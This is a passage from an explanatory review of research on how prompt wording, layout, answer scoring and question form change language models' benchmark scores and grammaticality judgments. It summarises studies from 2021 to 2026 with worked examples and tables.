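| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

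No rule was best everywhere. Many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are odd in themselves, and the correction removes exactly that clue.

Competition also can't explain every error. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that synonyms can change the outcome only if enough probability lies outside the listed options. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, at most 0.15 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, its total would be only 0.40, and the answer would stay the same.

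### Misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models follow the instruction in a prompt. They wrote more than 30 templates for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some contained the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?", and others contained a different question or an irrelevant sentence instead.

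T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% with a proper instruction and no examples. It also scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question correctly would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

When models also had examples to learn from, an irrelevant sentence worked as well as a proper instruction for every model tested, including GPT-3. Misleading instructions had mixed effects, and some kinds lowered scores. Without examples, T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind, despite some striking exceptions. The answer words mattered more than the instruction. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when "no" meant that the sentence followed and "yes" meant that it did not.

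Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with such prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving the prompts to people online, without feedback, and analyzing each person's first answer. When the prompt contained only an irrelevant complaint about inflections in English, people still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and were right 79% of the time. T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 75%.

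People did follow misleading instructions, though. Webson and colleagues chose sentences for which the question in the prompt and the intended question had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0% on the intended one, while T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closer to people than the other models did, but its results varied widely.

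It is therefore normal for people to ignore irrelevant text, but not a clear question. Researchers can't assume from a high score that the model was answering the question in the prompt.

### Separators, spaces and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the words alone and changed only the layout. They wrote a set of rules that generates formats people might plausibly use, by varying these features:

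| Feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| What follows a label such as "Passage" | A colon, two colons, a dash, a line break |
| What separates the parts of the prompt | A space, a comma, a line break, two vertical bars |
| Capitals in the labels | Passage, PASSAGE, passage |
| Numbering of options | 1, A, a, i, I |
| Punctuation around the number | (A), [A], A), A. |

They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five demonstrations in each prompt. The choice and order of demonstrations can change scores too, so they kept both fixed. For each task they tried ten formats and calculated the spread:

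spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. The spread reached 76 points for the version with 13 billion parameters. Ten formats are a small sample. With 320 formats and one demonstration, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

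A single small change could have a large effect:

| Change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6 | 63.8 |
| Number the sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Write "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4 | 71.4 |

Sclar and colleagues picked these cases because the effects were large. Of the single changes they sampled at random, 11% moved accuracy by at least 5 points. The first task in the table has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of 4.3% means that the format pushed the model toward wrong answers rather than just making it unsure.

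Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did worse with one format than with another, the 13-billion-parameter version did too only 57% of the time, barely above chance. Comparing models with a single format is therefore risky. If the 13-billion and 70-billion versions differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the result by at least as much. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so testing more questions in the same format would not have revealed the problem.

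### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the instruction's wording instead. They had GPT-3.5 write new versions of the instructions for 25 tasks and discarded those that changed the meaning, which left roughly 200 versions per task. They used human-written instructions for another 14 tasks. They collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models on the 39 tasks, each result being one model's answer to one question under one instruction. Sixteen of the models were open and instruction-tuned, and the team tested OpenAI's models on a smaller scale.

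Very similar instructions could have opposite effects on related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of the large Flan-T5 by 28% but raised that of the next larger version by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another.

The team measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every instruction and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks with fixed answers, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. For 15 of these 25 tasks, the team found two instructions under which most pairs of models ranked in opposite orders.

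Agreement on the harder tasks may have been better partly because those prompts included an example of the answer format. The team also counted an answer to these tasks as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, which they admit is somewhat strict. Some of the variation could therefore come from models wording correct answers differently.

### Completions and lettered options

Researchers can present the same multiple-choice question in two forms. In the completion form, the model sees only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the answers' words. In the lettered form, the model sees all the options and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters. With made-up probabilities, the bath question might give:

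| Option | Probability of the words | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A. Coffee cup | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| B. Whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.70 |
| C. Cup | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| D. Puddle | 0.004 | 0.15 |

The model fails the question as a completion but passes it with lettered options, because "bathtub" no longer competes. The lettered form also lets the model compare the options, which it needs to do for an option like "all of the above". But the model must then connect each letter with its option. A weaker model might always answer "A" and fail a question it would pass as a completion.

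The labels can also matter. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that changing them from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions.

### Rewording the answers

In the completion form, the score depends on which words the benchmark's writers chose. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, from June 2026, tested this with two sets of models trained from scratch on the same 120 billion tokens of text, one set in English and the other in Spanish translation. The models had 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Because their training texts had the same content, the researchers expected an English model and a Spanish model of the same size to know the same things.

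On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model was 5.3 points ahead of the Spanish one when the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers. A correction like Holtzman's narrowed this gap only to 4.4 points. When both models instead wrote their own answers after five examples, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

The team then had Claude reword the answers. Replacing only the correct answer with its most probable rewording raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 points for the smallest English model and about 14 for the two larger ones. Rewording only the wrong answers lowered it by 12 or 13 points. The method itself causes part of these changes, because an option with several wordings has more chances to get a high probability. The results show that wording can decide which answer a model picks, but not that a model knew the answers to another 14% of the questions.

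ParaEval, the fairer version, takes up to six wordings of every option, including the original, and scores the option by its most probable wording. The table compares the smallest models, with five examples in the prompt.

| Test | English, original wording (%) | Spanish, original wording (%) | English, ParaEval (%) | Spanish, ParaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
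| HellaSwag | 44.4 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 33.5 | 30.9 | 34.4 | 33.9 |

The gaps nearly disappeared, but the scores hardly rose, and some fell. The English models seem to have benefited from awkwardly worded wrong answers that were easy to reject. The team found a similar result within English, using a model trained on text translated into Spanish and back. This model trailed the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy by 2.3 points with the original wording and by 0.1 points with ParaEval.

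Two models may not learn equally well from the same content, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate. The English-only comparison makes the team's explanation more convincing because it used the same test in the same language for both models.

### Missing knowledge or faulty scoring?

One view of these results is that if changing a colon in the prompt makes a model fail a task, the model never had the knowledge being tested. A person who understands a passage can still classify it after someone retypes the labels in capitals, so a model that can't may have learned to respond to a certain kind of text rather than to its meaning.

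There is some evidence for this inside the models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the internal activity that two prompts with the same meaning produce. They derived an approximate limit on how far the answer's log probability can change between the prompts:

change in log probability ≤ sensitivity to internal changes × distance between the internal states

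In a small Llama model, the distance between the two prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones, even though the prompts shared a meaning. A high limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't require one. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how combinations of words in a question contribute to a model's answer. In their examples, a small change to the template substantially changed most of the important contributions, even when the answer stayed the same.

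But a model that fails with one prompt format may still have the knowledge being tested. Replacing colons with spaces gives the model no information about which answer is right, so if this change raises accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%, the model must already have been able to do most of the task. Its failure with the colons shows that it can't use this ability reliably.

The other view is that much of the variation comes from the scoring. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the usual probability scores with a method in which the model writes an answer and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it matches the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with probability scores. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when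 Gemini judged the answers. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92.

A judge isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, and both had correlations of about 0.96.

Better scoring removed most of the variation in total scores, but a model's answer to a particular question could still depend on the template. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right with each of two templates has the same accuracy both times, but it could get a different 20 wrong. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to a sample of questions, and correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%.

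Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how much of the variation comes from answers that the scoring program can't read. Mehta tested four models on seven tasks with five templates, which asked for formats such as a plain answer or JSON. The index is the difference between the best and worst accuracy across templates, like Sclar's spread. A second index is the difference between the highest and lowest share of readable answers.

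| Model | Range in accuracy (points) | Range in readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When the template asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually began with a code-block marker, which the instructions had ruled out. The program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, task and template, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of answers the program could read. Mehta cut every answer off after 24 tokens, although one template asked for reasoning before the answer, so the test itself probably caused some of the failures.

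An unreadable answer is a failure if another program has to use it, but it is weak evidence about whether the model knew the answer. Unreadable answers can't explain all of the spread between formats that Sclar and colleagues found. When they checked whether the model's written answer began with the right text, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. When they instead took the most probable of the allowed answers, so that no answer could be unreadable, the median spread was still 7.5 points.

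### Results from 2026

Newer results are compatible with both explanations. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They converted answers to a common form before comparing them, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same if they referred to the same option. For each question, they measured the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. On questions with a correct answer, this share averaged 94% when they reworded the instruction, 87% when they changed the layout and 83% when they changed the labels.

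Consistency was only 49% when Kamal and colleagues changed the order of the options, but this figure may be too low. They explain how they converted changed labels back to the originals but don't say whether they did the same for reordered options. If they compared the letters of the chosen options rather than their content, a model that always found the right answer would look inconsistent.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that one template was rarely best or worst for every question. The particular pairing of template and question accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual questions. A new way of combining the training signals from different wordings nearly halved this variation in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy. Since changing the model reduced the variation, the scoring can't have been the only cause.

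In Qin and colleagues' comparison of 50 open models, larger models, instruction-tuned models and models given examples were less sensitive. But the leading models were still sensitive in early 2026. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* cites a benchmark, Brittlebench, in which changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning lowered these models' accuracy by up to 12% and often changed their ranking. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after these experiments and may be less sensitive.

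### Reporting several formats

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats, and Mehta suggests giving the mean as well. Here are made-up results for two models on the same questions:

| Format | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question: … Answer: … | 78 | 74 |
| QUESTION: … ANSWER: … | 74 | 75 |
| Question … Answer … | 52 | 73 |
| Question: … (line break) Answer: … | 76 | 74 |
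| Question - … Answer - … | 70 | 74 |
| Mean | 70 | 74 |
| Range | 52–78 | 73–75 |

A researcher who used only the first format would report that model A is 4 points better. Over all five formats, model B is 4 points better on average, and its scores vary much less. The researcher could report this as "Model A, mean 70%, range 52–78%; model B, mean 74%, range 73–75%; five formats, chosen before testing."

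The share of readable answers helps to explain the low score. If the program could read only 65% of model A's answers in the third format, the model got 80% of the readable ones right (52 out of 65). The form of its answers would then be the main reason for the low score, although the questions it answered readably might also have been easier.

Researchers should report how many formats they tried, because the range of scores tends to widen as they try more. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. Testing every format on every question takes a lot of computation, so their program, FormatSpread, uses half of a fixed number of test answers to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tries formats on small batches of questions and tests the promising ones more. With 320 formats and 51,200 test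 answers, it estimated the range to within 1 point, while dividing the answers equally among the formats gave estimates that were off by as much as 4 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a company building a product around one task should compare models by each one's score with its best instruction, because the company can choose the prompt. They suggest that the developer of a general model should measure how well performance holds up across instructions, because users will word their requests in many ways. In their tests on the simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on Google's T5 with the best instructions but did worse on average.

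## Asking models for grammaticality judgments, from 2023

Linguists learn what speakers know about their language mainly by asking them, and researchers began asking chatbots too once they could answer questions. The answers don't always match the models' probabilities, and since 2023 linguists and computer scientists have disputed which of the two shows what a model knows.

### Eighty sentences, ten times each

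Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked this about 80 sentences, ten times each in random order, which gave 800 answers per model. The sentences, half of them grammatical, covered eight phenomena, including adjective order, negative polarity items and center embedding. Several came from research on grammatical illusions, which are ungrammatical sentences that people tend to accept at first, such as "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did".

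On average, 57% of the answers were correct and 75% were "yes". Half of the sentences were grammatical, so each model's accuracy on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can be calculated from its own two percentages, as in the last two columns.

| Model | "Yes" answers (%) | All correct (%) | Grammatical correct (%) | Ungrammatical correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
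| text-davinci-003 | 89.1 | 55.6 | 94.7 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0 | 57.0 | 82.0 | 32.0 |

A model that always said "yes" would get every grammatical sentence right and every ungrammatical one wrong, and text-davinci-003 came close to that. To separate this bias from the ability to tell the sentences apart, Dentella and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure from research on perception:

d′ = z(share of good sentences accepted) − z(share of bad sentences accepted)

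Here z converts a share into standard deviations from 50%. If a model accepts good and bad sentences at the same rate, d′ is zero, whatever that rate is. Someone who accepts 80% of the good sentences and 20% of the bad ones has a d′ of about 1.7. The models' d′ was about 0.63, so they distinguished good sentences from bad ones, but only weakly.

The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same sentence. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more frequent answer, out of a possible five. Counting only the more frequent answer for each sentence strengthened the bias toward "yes", raising its share from 75% to 85%.

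For comparison, 80 native speakers answered the same question by pressing one key for "correct" and another for "not correct". Each person judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times each. People were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers less often. Their accuracy also improved with repetition, but the models' accuracy did not. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meanings of words.

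The changing answers are weaker evidence for this than the low accuracy. The software picks each answer partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, two answers in a row will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, even though the model hasn't changed. Dentella and colleagues reply that chance should affect only how a model words its answer, not whether it says "yes" or "no". It is reasonable to expect this of a reliable assistant, but a model that doesn't manage it may still have learned the grammar.

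### The same sentences in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests both whether a model has learned the grammar and whether it has learned what "grammatically correct" means. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second sentence that differed only in the targeted feature, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. On these pairs, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on every phenomenon except center embedding.

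People also had trouble with center embedding. Their accuracy was 47.1%, slightly below chance. The ungrammatical sentences lacked a verb. For example, "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later" (shortened here) has no verb for what the athlete did with the trophy. Linguists had long known that people often fail to notice this kind of missing verb.

The probabilities also helped predict which sentences people would accept. The lower a sentence's surprisal compared with its partner's, the more people called it grammatical. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

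Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's wrong answers to factors such as tiredness and distraction, but some of the disagreement with the labels was systematic. One group of participants accepted all the sentences about pronouns, including one in which a foreman "saved themselves", which is grammatical for speakers who use "themselves" for one person. Sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" were labelled ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them.

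Finally, the instructions had differed slightly, since the people had to choose between two keys while the models could answer freely. Hu and colleagues gave four models the full human instructions, including the request to answer C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. The bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two older models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants, even by the original labels.

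So the bias depended heavily on how the researchers asked for an answer. The two davinci models had low accuracy under both sets of instructions, although they did well on pairs.

### Different standards for people and models

The original team's response, *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, August 2024), argues that Hu and colleagues overestimated the models by holding them to a different standard from people. The team had made this argument at greater length that April in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). The people had judged single sentences, but the models' near-perfect scores came from comparing paired sentences. People don't need to see a better version of a sentence to know that it is bad. The team also reports that no surprisal cut-off separated the good sentences from the bad ones well.

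The complaint about standards is fair for the sentence pairs, because an equal comparison would have let people choose between the two sentences as well. It doesn't apply to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which judged single sentences under the same instructions as people. Leivada and colleagues raise two other objections to those results.

One issue is how to code odd replies. When asked to answer C or N, one model wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a correct C. They left out another reply that contained neither letter. When Leivada and colleagues counted all such replies as wrong, people were again more accurate than the two davinci models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still did better than people.

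The newer models' training data may also have included the test sentences. They were online, and people were discussing them on social media, before Hu and colleagues ran their experiment. Such exposure could have raised the scores, but nobody has shown that it did.

Leivada and colleagues also warn against drawing general conclusions from one task. A model that matches people on one test may do so by chance, or may get its answers in a very different way. They apply the same caution to failure, and say their 2023 paper made only a narrow claim about how certain models judge certain sentences.

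The team also tested GPT-4 in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), using the 40 sentences for four phenomena that had been hard for earlier models. GPT-4 answered 80% of the questions correctly and people 76%. Its advantage came entirely from the grammatical sentences, where it was right 93.5% of the time. This implies about 67% accuracy on the ungrammatical ones, which is still above chance. GPT-4 changed its answer from one repetition to the next 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people. Dentella and colleagues think it unlikely that larger models alone will close the remaining gap. They tested GPT-4 in September 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

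Part of the dispute is about what a wrong answer means. *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) includes as evidence ChatGPT's answers when asked to compare two English sentences. Katzir doesn't distinguish a model's behavior from its competence, so a wrong judgment counts as a failure of competence. But a model's behavior includes the probabilities it gives to sentences as well as its answers, and for text-davinci-003 the two conflicted. Katzir's principle doesn't determine which should count.

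### Four tasks and three kinds of question

Hu and Levy compared the two methods more systematically in 2023. They tested six models on four tasks and measured performance on each task both directly from the models' probabilities and by asking the models questions.

| Task | Direct measurement | What the question asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | Probability of the true word | The most likely next word |
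| Compare two words | Is "arrow" more probable than "interview" after "The archer released the"? | The more likely of the two words |
| Judge one sentence | Is the good sentence of a pair more probable? | Whether this is a good sentence of English |
| Compare two sentences | The same | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2 |

The first task used 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles from March 2023, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. The two grammar tasks used 735 sentence pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP.

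They worded each question in three ways. For word prediction, the first and simplest version asked "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?", followed by the sentence without its last word. The text ended where the missing word belonged, so a model could do well by continuing it. The second version was an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant", also followed by the unfinished sentence. The third gave the unfinished sentence first, then the question, then "Answer:", so the model had to refer back to the sentence to supply the word.

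The direct measurement was nearly always the best. The exceptions included the davinci models on the word comparisons. Hu and Levy also calculated how closely the two methods agreed on individual items. The correlation generally weakened as the task became less like predicting a word and as the question became less like a sentence to continue. A wrong answer to an indirect question is therefore poor evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong too.

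Models that scored above chance did better when they were given both sentences than when they judged one at a time. But the scoring made single judgments harder. To get full marks, a model had to give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the good sentence and the reverse for the bad one, so a model biased toward "Yes" lost marks even if it could tell the sentences apart. The direct method only compared the two sentences.

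Hu and Levy gave no worked examples in their prompts, and note that examples might improve the answers. Examples had greatly improved the answers in Lampinen's experiment with nested sentences. Hu and Levy also don't advise against asking models questions altogether. Some questions are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed.

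### Harder questions for smaller models

If answering a question takes skills besides knowledge of grammar, models that lack those skills should score especially poorly when researchers ask for judgments instead of measuring the probabilities the models assign. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) tested this on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They tested grammar with BLiMP and Dentella and colleagues' sentences. Models did better when measured by probabilities than when asked questions, and this gap was largest in the small models and shrank as the models became more capable. Hu and Frank concluded that a demanding task can hide what a small model has learned, much as it can with a young child.

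Leivada and colleagues object that people find it extremely easy to judge a sentence, so it makes no sense to call the task demanding. But people come to the experiment already able to understand and answer a question, while a small language model may have learned a good deal of grammar from text without learning to do this reliably. Another objection is to Hu and Frank's question, which asked which of two sentences is "more grammatically correct". Leivada and colleagues think a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so it can't be more grammatical than another. The wording could confuse a model that took it literally, though the intended answer is clear enough.

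Another way to help a model is to put an explanation of the grammar rule in the prompt before asking for a judgment. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) has a large model write the explanation. This made models more accurate on minimal pairs, and small models gained the most. The result could mean that small models have trouble using what they have learned or, more simply, that the explanation gave them new information.

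### Nine ways to get a judgment

Hu and Levy had tried only basic versions of each method. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine methods on English pairs from BLiMP and Chinese pairs from a similar benchmark, CLiMP:

- Three methods used the sentence alone and took its total log probability, the average per token, or a compromise between the two.
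- Three put the sentence after a statement, "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", and scored the whole text in the same three ways.
- One put both sentences after a statement that A is acceptable and B is not, and checked which order was more probable.
- One asked the model to choose between A and B.
- One asked about each sentence separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

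The last method scores each sentence like this:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The sentence with the higher score counts as the model's choice, even if "Yes" is the more likely answer for both. In the made-up example about the keys to the cabinet, the model gave "Yes" 0.85 and "No" 0.10 for the good sentence, and 0.55 and 0.40 for the bad one. Under Hu and Levy's scoring, it gets one of the two wrong. Under Ide's, the good sentence scores 0.89 and the bad one 0.58, so the model passes.

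The table gives the results on BLiMP for five of the nine methods. The first three use total log probability, and "instruct" marks the instruction-tuned version of a model.

| Model | Sentence alone (%) | After statement (%) | Both after statement (%) | Choose A or B (%) | Compare "Yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6 | 84.4 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 70B instruct | 77.1 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
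| Mixtral | 82.5 | 84.0 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral instruct | 82.3 | 83.5 | 68.4 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2 57B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 62.7 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2 57B instruct | 79.7 | 80.1 | 58.5 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

Comparing "Yes" was the best method for five of the six models, and two of them slightly exceeded the 88.6% that individual people scored on BLiMP. The exception was the base version of Llama 3, which did worse this way than with any probability method that used one sentence at a time. In Chinese, putting the statement before the sentence worked best for every model. This also worked better than using the sentence alone in every comparison in both languages, so even a direct measurement improves when the text makes clear that it is about grammar.

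Asking models to choose between A and B worked less well, partly because they tended to favor one letter. Ide and colleagues randomized the order of the sentences, so this bias doesn't help a model on average, but it still causes errors.

The two best methods succeeded on different sentences. Most models did better on agreement when Ide and colleagues compared the probability of "Yes", and better on ellipsis and quantifiers when they used the statement. Sentence length affected the total probabilities more than the probability of "Yes". When Ide and colleagues combined several runs of both methods by voting, Qwen2 reached 90.2%, above its best result with either method alone.

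No method solved pairs in which the bad sentence has the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Averaged over the models and the two best methods, accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the others. People scored 83.1% and 89.7%. Changing the method can therefore reveal much knowledge that other methods miss, but some errors remain whichever method is used.

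### Does a model report its own probabilities?

When a speaker calls a sentence bad, linguists assume that the judgment draws on the same knowledge the speaker uses to talk. A model's accurate answers don't show that it is drawing on the knowledge it uses to produce text, because it could have learned from grammar books and online forums which sentences people call bad and be answering from that.

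Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a link between the answers and the probabilities in 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 sentence pairs, from BLiMP and from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and eight wordings of the question. For each pair they calculated two preferences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

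reported preference = log P(answer for sentence 1) − log P(answer for sentence 2)

For questions that showed both sentences, they averaged the reported preference over the two orders.

All the models scored above chance both ways. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured directly, and larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Song and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

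κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model gets 90% of the pairs right by each method. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, the methods would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. If they actually agree on 86.5%, which is only slightly more, kappa is 0.25, about the value Song and colleagues found.

They then tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than another model's. A simple comparison would be misleading, because some models are more alike than others, and a model is most like itself. They therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

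On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed most, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a twin's. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model did not improve the prediction further. A second experiment, on predicting words in Wikipedia, news, nonsense and random text, gave the same result.

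Song and colleagues conclude that models' answers about grammar reflect real knowledge, but that this knowledge is separate from what they use to produce sentences. They acknowledge that failing to find a link doesn't prove there is none, and that larger commercial models might behave differently. Even within one model, the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25, which left little room for a model's own probabilities to match its answers better than a twin's did. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong link, but it could have missed a weak one.

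### When asking beats measuring

Song and colleagues' larger models did slightly better when asked. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a much wider gap on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. As an answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Linguists call the stressed part the focus. Both answers are grammatical, and one is better only because of the question.

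Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, with six kinds of context, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Pasternak tested each model in three ways: by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences after the context, by a forced choice between A and B, and by a yes/no question about each sentence.

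For the forced choice, Pasternak ran every pair in both orders and added the log probabilities of the right answers, then did the same for the wrong ones. Here is an example with made-up probabilities:

| Order | "A" | "B" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sentence is A | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| Good sentence is B | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |

This model favors the letter A and picks it both times, so it scores 50% on its answers alone. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the right answers and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the wrong ones, so the model passes.

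All 17 models scored above chance when tested by probabilities, and the smaller ones scored highest with this method, as Hu and Frank would predict. Some larger models scored highest with forced choice. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% on forced choice with one wording and 91.7% with another, well above its score by probabilities, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3% on forced choice. The large models generally scored lowest on the yes/no question.

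Pasternak suggests that probabilities do badly here because models rarely put a word in bold or capitals without a reason. Both sentences in the pair are therefore improbable, which makes it hard to tell which one the context favors. In a forced choice, the model receives text that already contains the marking, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have produced the marking itself.

To check this, Pasternak marked the stress with random strings of symbols that no writer would use. Accuracy fell with both methods, but less with the forced choice, even after a correction for the different starting points. The forced choice now significantly beat probabilities in 12 of 34 comparisons, up from five. Accuracy with probabilities stayed above chance in every model, so what the models had learned about stress didn't depend on capitals or bold type.

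Without the context, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some pairs could be solved without it. The effect was too small to explain the main results. A bigger limitation is that the experiment covers only one phenomenon. It doesn't overturn Hu and Levy's results on ordinary sentences.

Three of these experiments also have conflicting results on whether to ask for a choice or a yes/no answer, perhaps partly because of the scoring.

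| Experiment | Yes/no question | Forced choice | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Levy | Each answer must be right | Average over both orders | Forced choice |
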